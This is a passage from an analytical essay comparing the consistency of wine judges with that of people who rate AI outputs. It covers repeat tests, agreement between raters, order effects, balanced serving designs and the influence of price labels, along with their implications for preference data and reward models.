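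Three days later, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 percent). When they had first called an answer much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9 percent). When they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent), not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

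A simple model gives a sense of what 68 percent means. Suppose the rater has a stable preference in every comparison, and each judgment follows it with probability *p*, independently of the other judgment. The two judgments match if both follow the preference or neither does:

$$P(\text{match}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.68 gives *p* = 0.80, so each judgment follows the rater's stable preference about four times out of five. Mismatches are more frequent than one in five because either of the two judgments can depart from that preference. For strong preferences *p* is about 0.85, and for slight ones about 0.71.

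The model overstates the raters' consistency because it assumes that every comparison is equally hard. The same 68 percent would appear if they had a firm preference in 36 percent of comparisons and tossed a coin in the other 64 percent, since half of the tosses would match by chance. Any mixture of easy and hard comparisons gives an average below 80 percent. The response scale, however, understates their consistency, because a rater who preferred one answer on the first day and called the two about the same on the second counted as a mismatch without having changed sides.

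The sample is also too small for precise estimates. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 78 percent, which would put *p* between about 0.68 and 0.87. They weren't fully independent, since they came from ten people, so the real uncertainty is wider. Even the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. If strength of preference made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six. The gap is believable mainly because it fits Thurstone's model, which predicts that choices vary most when two items make nearly the same impression.

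The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their model on only the strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 comparisons in which a participant had preferred one side. Discarding uncertain choices is a sensible way to get cleaner data, but it means the model's 72.8 percent accuracy describes only the cases that people found clear.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, ran a repeat test on an easier kind of judgment. Eight people rated how similar two AI answers were, on a scale of one to five. Each saw three of the pairs a second time, with the two answers swapped and at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeated ratings on each measure, 16 were identical to the first for overall similarity, 19 for similarity of meaning, and 18 for similarity of form, such as layout and sentence style. No rating moved by more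 than one point. These ratings were much more consistent than the preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but the raters may have remembered their first ratings after only a dozen or so items, and they did not judge which answer was better.

### Several raters on the same answers

Agreement between people who rate AI outputs varies widely with what they have to judge. The largest of the recent data sets covers long research reports written by AI. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hired 16 people with at least a master's degree to choose the better of two reports on the same question. At least three of them judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Two experts picked the same report 71.4 percent of the time, and the votes were unanimous for 57.8 percent of pairs.

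Because two people tossing coins would agree half the time, researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which sets chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.714 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.428$$

This is "moderate" agreement on the usual verbal scale. It was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and lowest for the arts (0.348) and daily life (0.371). Two experts agreed on about 75 percent of the pairs about law and 67 percent of those about the arts.

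Lv and colleagues treat 71.4 percent as a practical upper limit on how well any model could predict the experts' majority verdicts, and note that their own model, at 65.7 percent, is not far below it. But the limit could be much higher. If the winner is obvious in 43 percent of pairs and the experts choose at random in the rest, even a perfect predictor would match the majority only 71 percent of the time. If instead every pair has a better report, which each expert picks with probability 0.83, a majority of three would pick it 92 percent of the time. A perfect predictor would then match the majority 92 percent of the time too, far more often than their model does. With three votes per pair, both situations produce the same rate of agreement and the same share of unanimous verdicts, so distinguishing them would require more votes on each pair or repeat tests.

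Agreement was lower for research ideas. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models read four related papers and propose an experiment. Three senior computer science undergraduates then compared 90 pairs of proposals from different models and chose the one in each pair that was more suitable as a next experiment. They had a written guide and had done a practice round, which led to changes in the instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.238.

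The researchers also slipped in four comparisons between a real proposal and a fake one, made by filling a crude template with keywords. The same three students spotted the fake in 11 of 12 judgments. By majority verdict, two of the four AI models won nearly 80 percent of their comparisons, and the other two won a little over 20 percent. An AI judge had ranked the four models in the same order. Even when votes are too noisy to show which of two proposals is better, dozens of comparisons can show which model usually writes better ones.

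How much that difference matters depends on what a developer does with the ratings. Ranking models requires only that the average be right, and training also averages over many comparisons. But if the developer then selects individual proposals to spend months on, the reliability of each choice depends on the votes on that proposal.

Qiu and colleagues found that agreement depended on which aspect of the answers people were rating. When the same people rated the same pairs, alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Anyone can see whether both answers contain a bulleted list, but deciding whether they make the same points requires reading them and judging which points matter. If a panel is asked for one overall verdict, its members may therefore agree most on the aspects that take the least thought to judge.

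Proposals for AI safety research are among the hardest things to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can stand in for experienced researchers in judging them, which requires pairs of proposals on which the researchers themselves agree. Its benchmark has 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77 percent. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, so the model probably had some ability to predict the researchers' choices, but not much.

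The 77 percent figure was calculated after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the labels in which people reported strong confidence. Discussion can bring people closer to the truth if one of them has noticed a flaw the others missed, but it can also bring them closer to whoever argues best. Either way, the revised scores are no longer independent. Two safety researchers working alone must agree less often than this about an ordinary pair of proposals, perhaps much less often.

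### Wine judges and AI raters on one scale

Studies of wine mostly report correlations between scores, and studies of AI outputs report how often people make the same choice. The two can be converted. If scores follow normal distributions and two sets of scores correlate at *r*, then both sets put a randomly chosen pair of samples in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

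(with the arcsine in radians). The formula gives 50 percent for a correlation of 0 and 100 percent for a correlation of 1. In the table, the percentages for wine and the other professions come from this formula, while researchers reported the percentages for AI outputs.

| Judgments compared | Correlation | Same choice between two samples |
|---|---|---|
| Two wine competitions | 0.11 | 54% |
| Two wine judges | 0.34 | 61% |
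| One wine judge, twice | 0.50 | 67% |
| Two people in one of six other professions | 0.37 to 0.75 | 62 to 77% |
| One person in those professions, twice | 0.70 to 0.91 | 75 to 86% |
| One rater of AI answers, three days apart | | 68% |
| Two experts on AI research reports | | 71% |
| Safety researchers on proposals, clear cases after discussion | | 77% |

A person choosing between two chatbot answers repeats the choice about as often as a wine judge would. This is striking because wine judging has such a poor reputation, but it may be a coincidence, since the AI figure comes from only ten raters. The experts who judged research reports agreed with one another more often than the chatbot users agreed with themselves. That would be very odd if both groups had judged the same material, because people who change their minds also agree less reliably with others. The likely explanation is that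 the materials and the people differed, and that the chatbot users could call two answers equal.

### Which samples the judges get

Much of the variation in these figures comes from differences in the samples rather than in the judges. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is due to differences between samples, so it rises when the samples differ more.

A typical judge in Hodgson's data scores the same wine with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the judge's long-run average scores for the different wines in a flight also have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the judge's reliability is 3.6² / (3.6² + 3.6²), or 0.50. Reliability rises to 0.80 if the spread among the wines is twice as large, and falls to 0.20 if it is half as large. An equally consistent judge could therefore look skilled in one competition and incompetent in another because the wines differ more in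 the first.

This objection applies to Ashton's comparison of professions, where part of the gap in reliability probably reflects the narrower range of what wine judges assess. Weather forecasters see both clear days and thunderstorms, and hospital doctors see both healthy and dying patients, while a competition judge may taste thirty Chardonnays that their makers all thought good enough to enter. Bodington similarly finds that the results of repeat tests depend on how much the repeated wine differs from the others in the tasting.

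AI researchers deliberately change how different the compared outputs are, and not always in the same direction. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors or disorganized citations, then kept only the best two for each question, because easy choices are of little use for training a model. Their 71.4 percent agreement is therefore on pairs of fairly good reports. For the study of personal facts, researchers instead picked, from 100 questions per person, the 15 on which the two answers differed most, so the 68 percent may overstate how often people would repeat an everyday choice. Baig and colleagues filtered on the raters' confidence, which also favors easy pairs.

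The differences between topics are ambiguous in the same way. Lv and colleagues attribute the higher agreement on law to claims about law being easier to verify than claims about the arts. That is plausible, but the AI systems' reports on law may also have differed more in quality. Separating the two explanations would require an independent measure of the reports' quality, or at least having the experts judge the same pairs twice. If experts change their own judgments as often on law as on the arts but agree with each other more on law, their standards for law really are more alike.

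The spread in quality between a model's answers usually shrinks as developers train it. Early in training, one of two answers is often plainly worse. Later, the model rarely makes plain mistakes, and the rater has to choose between two good-looking answers. Agreement should then fall even if the raters work as carefully as before, and a developer who sees the drop might wrongly dismiss them. If agreement holds steady instead, the developer has reason to ask what the raters are using to tell the answers apart.

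### Replies in the judges' defense

One response to Hodgson's results from people who organize and study wine competitions is that competitions are a bad place to taste. Palates tire, so even an able judge may give the same wine 92 in the morning and 86 after tasting fifty others. The International Wine and Spirits Competition in London limits judges to about 65 wines a day to prevent palate fatigue, according to *Factors explaining differences in wine experts' ratings* (Livat, Remaud and Fernández-Olmos, 2024).

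Fatigue must account for some of the scatter, but we can't tell from these studies how much. The tasters on the Australian course knew they were being tested and had every reason to concentrate, yet half were not significantly reliable on white wines. But their flights were also large, so they may have been tired too. Giving the same duplicates to fresh and tired judges would show how much fatigue matters.

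The reply has less force for AI raters. Some work through long queues and get tired, as Kraus and Kroll warn. But the people who changed their minds about chatbot answers had a task that took roughly half an hour, and they could reread both answers as often as they liked. Lack of time may be the closer equivalent. One reader of the online post about *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion took about 10 minutes per proposal, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion so fast. That seems right for a research plan that might take months to carry out. An easy test would be to give the same researchers an hour per proposal and see whether they agree more.

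Another reply is that judges are consistent at the extremes, where consistency matters most. The California judges were most consistent on wines they rejected, so a competition that only weeded out bad wine could do it fairly well. Raters of AI outputs also do well on extreme cases. The students caught the template proposal 11 times out of 12. When Qiu and colleagues showed raters two copies of the same answer as an attention check, 46 of 48 ratings were the highest possible similarity score, and the other two were one point lower.

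This reply also applies to raters of AI outputs, but only when an extreme sample looks extreme to the judge. A corked wine is easy to recognize, and so is a proposal made of keywords. An answer with a serious mistake in a field the rater doesn't know may look ordinary, so the rater scores it in the middle of the range, where judgments are least stable. Hodgson's judges were also weakest at the top, among the wines in contention for medals. A developer trying to improve an already capable model is nearly always working in that part of the range.

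One reply is that disagreement among tasters isn't error. Livat and colleagues begin by quoting the wine researcher Parr, who calls differences among tasters "valid data in themselves". Tasters have different training and memories. Winemakers learn to look for defects, while sommeliers and critics think about the drinker. In research that Livat and colleagues review, experts with different qualifications agreed about overall quality but not about particular attributes, and some saw a slight fault where others saw part of a style. If critics differ because their tastes differ, a drinker can follow a critic with similar tastes, which would be more useful than a single agreed score.

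Their own data support the reply only in part. They analyzed 18,224 scores that 91 judges gave to 5,395 wines at the London competition in 2022. Women gave lower scores than men, and buyers for restaurants and bars gave lower scores than buyers for shops. These differences reflect strictness more than taste. A judge who takes two points off all wines still ranks them in the same order, but a winery whose wine goes to a strict team may lose a medal as a result. The competition assigns judges to teams before each session, so the winery can do nothing about it.

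Judges also scored more strictly when their teammates were strict. They saw their teammates' names and titles before they began, and they gave higher scores when the team included a Master of Wine, the most prestigious qualification in the trade, and lower scores when it included more women. A chair then led the session and resolved disagreements. Agreement within such a team will therefore overstate how well the judges would have agreed if they had worked separately.

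When judges compare two answers, it doesn't matter how strict each judge is. Their tastes still differ, which may explain much of the disagreement about reports on the arts. Taste is a weaker explanation for law and regulation, where the experts still disagreed about a quarter of the pairs. The experts were judging whole reports, so some of the disagreement may have been about style or coverage, but the votes don't include reasons.

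Differences in taste cannot explain why judges disagree with themselves. In Ashton's averages, the variance in scores that does not repeat is about three times the variance that lasting personal tastes could explain. The chatbot users were judging answers to their own questions, written for them alone, so their own preference was the only standard that applied. When they chose again three days later, about a third of their choices changed.

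## Experiments that change the order of samples

Hodgson's three identical glasses stood at different places in the flight, with different wines around them. Some of the differences in the scores a judge gave them may therefore be an order effect, which is a change in judgment caused by a sample's place in the sequence or by the samples before it. Unlike most other noise, organizers can partly control this effect because they decide the order.

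### How order can change a judgment

Some order effects are physical. Tannin and sugar from one wine linger into the next (carryover), and the palate tires (fatigue).

Even with no residue in the mouth, a decent wine may seem better after a poor one than after a superb one, simply because the judge compares them. In practice, it is hard to tell this contrast effect from carryover. Bodington passes on reports from judges who feel tempted to give a dry, acidic wine a high rating because it is refreshing after several sweeter and more alcoholic ones, and either mechanism could explain this.

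A judge's standard can also drift. A judge who must score each wine before tasting the next has to decide what 85 points means without knowing how good the later wines will be, and may hold back high scores early on. Bodington also mentions that judges may rate every wine relative to the first, or relative to some combination of the most recent ones.

Memory matters when judges taste every sample before naming a favorite. With five wines, they have to compare the last, which they have just swallowed, with their memory of the first.

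### One wine poured as several

In *Order in Choice: Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people in Ontario that they would taste several local wines of one grape variety. They then served each person two, three, four or five glasses of the same wine, so quality could not affect the result. Tasters had about 25 seconds for each small glass and 10 seconds between glasses, then chose one favorite. If order had no effect, each position would get about the same number of choices.

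Of the 32 people who tasted two glasses, about 70 percent preferred the first. The first glass was also preferred more often than the second and third in every longer sequence. In sets of four and five, the last glass was preferred more often than the two or three before it, but only among the half of the tasters who scored higher on a wine-knowledge questionnaire. Knowing about wine did not prevent order effects, and in sets of two and three, the knowledgeable tasters favored the first glass even more strongly than the others.

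Mantonakis and colleagues explain both advantages as a running contest. The first wine starts as the favorite, each new wine challenges the current favorite, and the challenger wins 30 percent of the time. The first of *n* wines must survive *n* − 1 challenges, so its chance of being the final choice is 0.7^(*n*−1). A wine in a later position *k* must win its own challenge and survive the rest, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7^(*n*−*k*). The contest predicts these shares of the final choices:

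| Wines tasted | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The last wine has to win only one comparison, so its share stays at 30 percent while the first wine's share falls. On this account, less knowledgeable tasters compare the wines less persistently and stay with an early favorite.

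The model fits the results closely, but only with the added assumption that later favorites are harder to beat. It also predicts an advantage for the last of three wines, which the knowledgeable tasters did not show. The evidence for a last-wine advantage comes from only 40 knowledgeable tasters who had four or five glasses. About 12 of them chose the last glass, whereas about 9 would have done so if choices were spread evenly, and chance would produce 12 or more roughly one time in six. The first-wine advantage is better supported because it appeared at every sequence length and in both groups.

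Tastings of identical wines reveal an order effect clearly, but they don't show how often it would change the result of a real tasting. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 70 percent preference for the first wine corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. The second wine would have to be good enough to win 70 percent of unbiased comparisons to have an even chance against the first. An order effect of this size could easily decide between two similar wines, but it would rarely make a bad wine beat a good one.

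### Tastings outside the laboratory

At a liquor shop in Wellington, New Zealand, groups of about 30 people tasted seven whiskies in an evening without knowing the order, with beer and water in between. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 136 of these tastings. On average, the last whisky got the most votes for best taste and the highest final score (8.59 out of 10, against 8.16 for the middle whisky), while the first whisky had no advantage.

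The shop's manager chose the order and tended to put stronger whiskies later, and the customers liked strong whisky. After adjusting for strength, age and other recorded differences, Quigley-McBride and colleagues still found that scores rose by about 0.10 points per position. That would account for 0.3 of the 0.43-point difference between the middle whisky and the last. Position explained about 4 percent of the variation in scores, and strength about 18 percent. But the manager may also have put the most interesting whiskies last, and adjusting for age and strength would not remove the effect of that choice.

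At a competition for Beaujolais Nouveau in Lyon, researchers served each of 19 juries the same wine twice without telling them, once as the first wine in a series of 10 to 12 and again as the next to last. The wine's average score rose from 79.8 in the first position to 83.0 in the later one in 2012, and from 81.8 to 83.9 in 2013. A silver medal required 81 points, and the wine's chances of a medal were 1.9 times as high in the later position in 2012 and 1.4 times as high in 2013.

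Cautious scoring at the start would explain the rise. The wines tasted in between probably also mattered, because they differed from jury to jury. In 2012, the highest and lowest jury averages for the wine were 12 points apart when it was tasted first and 21 points apart when it was tasted next to last.

In the technical challenge on the television show *The Great British Bake Off*, professional judges taste the contestants' versions of one dish without knowing who made which, and rank them. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that these judges, by contrast, favored the first dish they tasted, both in Britain and in other English-language versions of the show. The last dish had no advantage.

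No single rule explains all these results. The running contest predicts the whisky votes fairly well. With seven samples, it predicts that the first gets 12 percent of the choices and the second 5 percent, with the share then rising steadily to 30 percent for the last. But it also predicts an advantage for the last dish on *Bake Off* whenever the judges had a long row to taste. The Beaujolais result is easier to reconcile because those judges scored each wine as they went, and early caution can lower a score without affecting a ranking made at the end. The whisky and baking results still conflict, perhaps because of the order the whisky shop chose. An organizer can't correct for position by subtracting a standard amount, because even the direction of the effect varies.

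### Balanced serving orders

Sensory laboratories instead vary the order between judges so that its effects cancel. The simplest way is to draw a random order for each judge. With few judges, however, one sample may still come first too often by chance, and a balanced design prevents this. The following one is for four samples and four judges:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
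| Judge 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Judge 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Judge 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each sample appears once in every position, which makes the table a Latin square. Each sample also comes directly after every other sample exactly once. Not all Latin squares have this second property. In the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, for example, sample B follows A three times, so any carryover from A would affect B more than the other samples. In 1989 MacFie and colleagues published designs for food tests that balance both position and the preceding sample.

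Suppose that whichever sample comes first gets 3 points too many, and the others each get 1 point too few. Over the four judges, every sample gains 3 points once and loses 1 point three times, so the errors cancel in its average. Judge 1's scores are still wrong. If D is really 2 points better than A, Judge 1 will tend to score A 2 points higher, because A came first.

Balancing has turned a bias in the averages into noise in the individual scores. In this example the position effect has a variance of 3. If a judge's scores for one wine would otherwise have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, changing the wine's position raises it to about 4.0. A statistician can estimate the average position effect from balanced data and subtract it, but effects that differ from judge to judge are harder to remove.

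The judges must also taste in different orders for this to work. In Lyon, all the members of a jury tasted in the same order because separate orders were too difficult to organize. The position effect was therefore a bias they all shared, and averaging their scores did not reduce it.

A competition in that situation can still try to reduce the effect. The Lyon juries took a 10 to 15 minute break between series and tasted a warm-up wine before starting. In 2013 the organizers used three warm-up wines of different quality and discussed how to score them. The order effect shrank from about 3 points to about 2, and the juries' scores for the repeated wine were closer together. The warm-up may well have helped, since judges who already know the range of quality have less reason to start cautiously, but two years with different vintages are not enough to show that it did.

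### People who label text and speech

Apart from palate fatigue and lingering tastes, the causes of order effects in tasting can also affect people who rate AI outputs. A rater's attention can flag, a clumsy answer can make the next one seem better by comparison, and a rater's standard for what counts as "helpful" can shift over an afternoon. Memory should matter less when both answers stay on the screen, but it may still matter when each is a twenty-page report.

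The best experiment with annotators changed the order of questions, not the order of texts. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned versions of the task. Annotators who went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language called 54.4 percent offensive. Those who looked for offensive language first called 59.0 percent offensive. Hate-speech labels were also slightly more common on the first pass, at 33.5 percent compared with 31.8 percent on the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have done worse work on the second pass.

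The screen layout also affected the labels. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen applied both labels least often, using "offensive" 51.6 percent of the time and "hate speech" 26.8 percent. All the groups had the same definitions and tweets. Models trained on the five sets of labels made noticeably different predictions, so a developer's choice of screen design can affect what a model predicts.

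For some judgments, earlier samples give raters useful information. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate the emotion in short recordings of speech. One group heard the clips in random order, and another heard each passage in its original order. The second group's ratings were closer to the speakers' own reports of how they felt. For speakers who were not under stress, the average gap between annotators' and speakers' ratings of excitement was 1.67 points with the original order and 1.82 with random order. But the annotators who heard the clips in their original order agreed with one another slightly less.

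Random order would have looked like the better method if judged by consensus alone. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the original order, because speakers rated their feelings once for a whole passage and not for each clip. Still, a listener can learn something about the speaker from earlier clips, unlike a wine taster, who learns nothing about a wine's quality from the wine before it. Raters judging one reply in a long chatbot conversation also need to read the earlier turns in order, although shuffling unrelated conversations would do no harm.

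Evidence that raters judge a text by contrast with the ones before it is mostly anecdotal. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective. Two annotators rescored 250 texts four months later, and their old and new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42. Different neighboring texts may have contributed, but low correlations were likely anyway because the researchers had chosen mostly texts on which the annotators disagreed sharply. Larger analyses often leave out item order. For example, *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about offensive language, does not account for it.

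### Swapping two AI answers

The obvious test for position bias in raters is to show a pair of answers again with the sides reversed. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, did this with about 2,000 pairs in ten Indian languages, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90 percent of the time, so a strong position bias is unlikely. But each verdict was the majority of three votes, and many of the choices were easy because the models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that sometimes wrote gibberish. A modest bias could still have affected close pairs.

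*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people chose the same position when two answers were shown in both orders. It reported 20 percent, which is the larger of two shares, one for choosing the first answer both times and one for choosing the last both times. Choosing at random would give about 25 percent for each. A figure below 25 percent doesn't rule out position bias, because the bias appears as a difference between the two shares. A rater with shares of 20 and 5 percent, for example, would be clearly biased. The AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed a similar pattern, choosing the first answer both times in 15.0 percent of comparisons and the second in 4.2 percent.

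Two further studies did not swap the order. In the large set of ratings published in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), people preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, as Thurstone's model would predict for an effect of order. But stronger models may have written more of the second answers, and the researchers could not tell the two explanations apart. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged AI debates about four detective stories. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so any advantage of speaking first cannot be separated from differences between the stories.

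This is very little evidence for such a common task, and the two proper tests used answers from models that are now old. Developers can easily protect against order bias by assigning sides at random, though this has the same limits as a balanced serving order. Suppose unbiased raters would choose the better answer 70 percent of the time, and coming first gives the same advantage as in the two-glass wine test. The better answer then wins about 84 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. The average is 67 percent, so a reward model trained on many such choices would still learn which answer is better. But if each pair gets only one vote, half the votes would be no better than chance, because those raters would see the better answer second.

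Nobody seems to have tested whether one pair of answers affects a rater's choice in the next pair. The effect may be small, because a run of poor answers should make both answers in the next pair look better, leaving the choice between them much the same. This doesn't apply to raters who score answers one at a time or decide whether an answer is safe enough to release. A developer could measure the effect by showing some raters an average answer after five bad ones, and others the same answer after five good ones.

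## Experiments that change the price, label or appearance

A label effect comes from what judges believe about a sample, such as its price, its origin or, for a text, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Experimenters isolate the effect by presenting the same sample under two descriptions. If the ratings differ consistently, the description must be responsible, because nothing else has changed.

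### One wine at two prices

The best-known price experiment is in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), by Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues. They gave wine to twenty people in a brain scanner and told them what each wine cost, sometimes falsely. For example, they served the same $45 wine sometimes at its real price and sometimes as a $5 wine. People found the same wine more pleasant at the higher price, but did not find its taste any more intense. When they tasted without prices, their ratings of pleasantness had no relation to what the wines really cost.

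A higher price also raised activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that neuroscientists associate with experienced pleasantness. This is some evidence that the tasters enjoyed the wine more and were not just giving the answer they thought they should, although the activity might also reflect the pleasant thought of drinking something expensive. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, ran a similar scanner study with three €12 wines presented as costing €3, €6 or €18. Each person took 108 sips of about a quarter of a teaspoon, and the stated price again affected pleasantness.

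Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, wanted a setting closer to ordinary drinking, so they set up a stand at a public open night at the University of Basel. Their 140 volunteers each tasted six small glasses in random order, three red wines without a price and the same three with one. The middle wine always carried its real price of 32 Swiss francs. The cheapest carried either its real price of 10 francs or four times as much, and the most expensive carried either its real price of 65 francs or about a quarter of it. People rated pleasantness and intensity from 1 to 6:

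| Wine | Price shown | Pleasantness | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 francs | None | 2.53 | 2.73 |
| 10 francs | 10 francs | 2.53 | 2.78 |
| 10 francs | 40 francs | 3.04 | 3.01 |
| 65 francs | None | 2.36 | 3.72 |
| 65 francs | 65 francs | 2.60 | 3.76 |
| 65 francs | 16 francs | 2.36 | 3.69 |

Tasters rated the cheap wine half a point more pleasant when its price was given as 40 francs. That put it above the 32-franc wine, which was shown at its true price and scored 2.66. The expensive wine's pleasantness rating did not fall significantly when its price was given as 16 francs.

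This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the p-value of 0.02 for the cheap wine fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, and Werner and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they ran. The expensive wine's score fell by 0.24 points, but with this much scatter the true change could be anything from a fall of about 0.7 to a rise of about 0.3, so a markdown may matter as much as a markup. The experiment supports the general claim that prices affect liking better than it supports the claim that only high prices do. The scanner studies also support the general claim.

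The tasters could tell these wines apart by intensity. They rated the expensive wine about a point more intense than the cheap one whether or not they saw a price, and a false price made no significant difference. A label may influence ratings of a specific property of the wine less than ratings of how good it is. If the same is true of AI outputs, knowing which model wrote an answer should bias a rater's count of unsupported claims less than it biases an overall grade.

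Labels can also change specific descriptions. In *Chemical Object Representation in the Field of Consciousness*, Brochet describes serving 57 tasters the same mid-range Bordeaux twice, a week apart, once with a table wine's label and once with that of a prestigious *grand cru*. The tasters gave it different scores. They used "good" 40 times for the supposed *grand cru* and 12 times for the supposed table wine, which resembles the effect of price. But they also used "woody" 28 times for the supposed *grand cru* and twice for the supposed table wine. Woodiness is a specific property, though one that people expect of expensive Bordeaux. Brochet's account comes from a prize application and gives less detail than a journal paper would, so it is hard to rule out other causes, such as the order of the labels.

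### When a price helps and when it hurts

In *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?*, Almenberg and Dreber (2011) varied both the price of a wine and when people learned it. They too found that a high price raised ratings and a low price did not lower them. The increase came from revealing the high price before the tasting, and it was considerable, but only among women. They concluded that a host can safely tell guests what the wine cost.

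In a small pilot study, by contrast, a low price reduced people's preference for a wine more clearly than a high price increased it. Goldstein, in *Half-Blind Tasting*, gave people at Berkeley two glasses of the same white wine, one from a bottle with its label and price visible and one from an identical bottle in a brown paper bag. When the visible price was $5, only 26 percent of 35 people preferred the wine from that bottle. When it was $50, 59 percent of 18 people did, but the group was too small to distinguish that result from an even split.

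Expectations could explain the disagreement. Goldstein's participants usually spent about $15 on a bottle, so $5 was well below their norm, whereas 16 francs may have seemed normal to visitors in Basel. Goldstein's participants could also see the whole label, and a cheap-looking one may have put them off. None of these experiments is large enough to settle whether low prices lower ratings less than high prices raise them.

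*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues added vinegar to beer. People who heard about the vinegar before drinking gave lower ratings than people who heard about it after drinking but before rating. If a label or warning only changed what people were willing to say, its timing should not matter. The warning seems to have changed the taste, or at least what the drinkers paid attention to while tasting.

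An organizer who can't hide a label forever should collect the score before revealing it. The AI comparison platform Arena shows the models' names only after the user has voted. A rater who sees the name first will read the whole answer with it in mind, and asking the rater to disregard it at the end may be too late.

### Whether the price is worth knowing

The tasters may have been responding sensibly. Antonio Rangel, who worked on the 2008 scanner study, argued in Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* that a brain with noisy measurements of an experience should add other information it trusts. People believe that better wine costs more, so they use the price.

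Whether that is sensible depends on how well price predicts enjoyment when tasters don't know the price. Goldstein and colleagues collected 6,175 ratings by 506 people of 523 wines, priced from $1.65 to $150. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which, and tasters had to rate each wine before discussing it. People without wine training rated a wine that cost ten times as much about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. The 12 percent who had some training, such as a sommelier course, rated it about 7 points higher, though the evidence for this increase is weak (p = 0.095).

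Both effects are tiny. Together, price and training explained about half a percent of the variation in individual ratings. An untrained drinker who relies on price is therefore using a clue that doesn't predict their own enjoyment. For a trained drinker, price may be slightly informative.

Training doesn't seem to make people ignore such clues, either. Masset and Raub (2022), in *Make wine shine*, gave groups of 24 to 34 tasters five identical wines. The tasters did not notice, and misleading information changed which wines they preferred. Experienced tasters adjusted their ratings more than the others, perhaps because they knew better what the information was supposed to mean.

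Rangel's argument is stronger for AI raters, because a model's reputation probably does predict the quality of its answers. A user deciding whether to trust an answer should consider that reputation, but a rater in a test of which model is better should ignore it, because the developer wants new evidence. If the rater favors the famous model because of its reputation, the result partly repeats what the developer already believed, and anyone who combines the result with that belief counts the reputation twice.

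### White wine dyed red

The study that people most often cite against wine experts is about color, and in popular retellings, experts couldn't tell white wine from red. In *Visual cues can be deceptive*, for example, Russo (2024) calls the tasters experts and "54 professionals".

In *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001), 54 undergraduates at Bordeaux's faculty of oenology (the study of wine) smelled and tasted a white Bordeaux and a red one, and each listed words for their odors. For every word, the student said which wine had more of that smell. A week later, the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order and used them to compare two new glasses in the same way. Both held the white wine from the first session, but one had been colored with a red dye made from grape pigments.

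The students now gave most of the red-wine words, such as blackcurrant and cherry, to the dyed wine, and the white-wine words to the undyed one. Nobody asked them how good the wines were or whether the red one was really red. The experiment therefore did not test whether they could spot a fake if they were looking for one, or whether they could recognize quality.

The method may also exaggerate the effect. A student whose two glasses smelled alike still had to assign "blackcurrant" to one of them, and color was the obvious thing to go by. The results would look much the same whether color changed how the wine smelled to students or only helped them choose between glasses that smelled alike.

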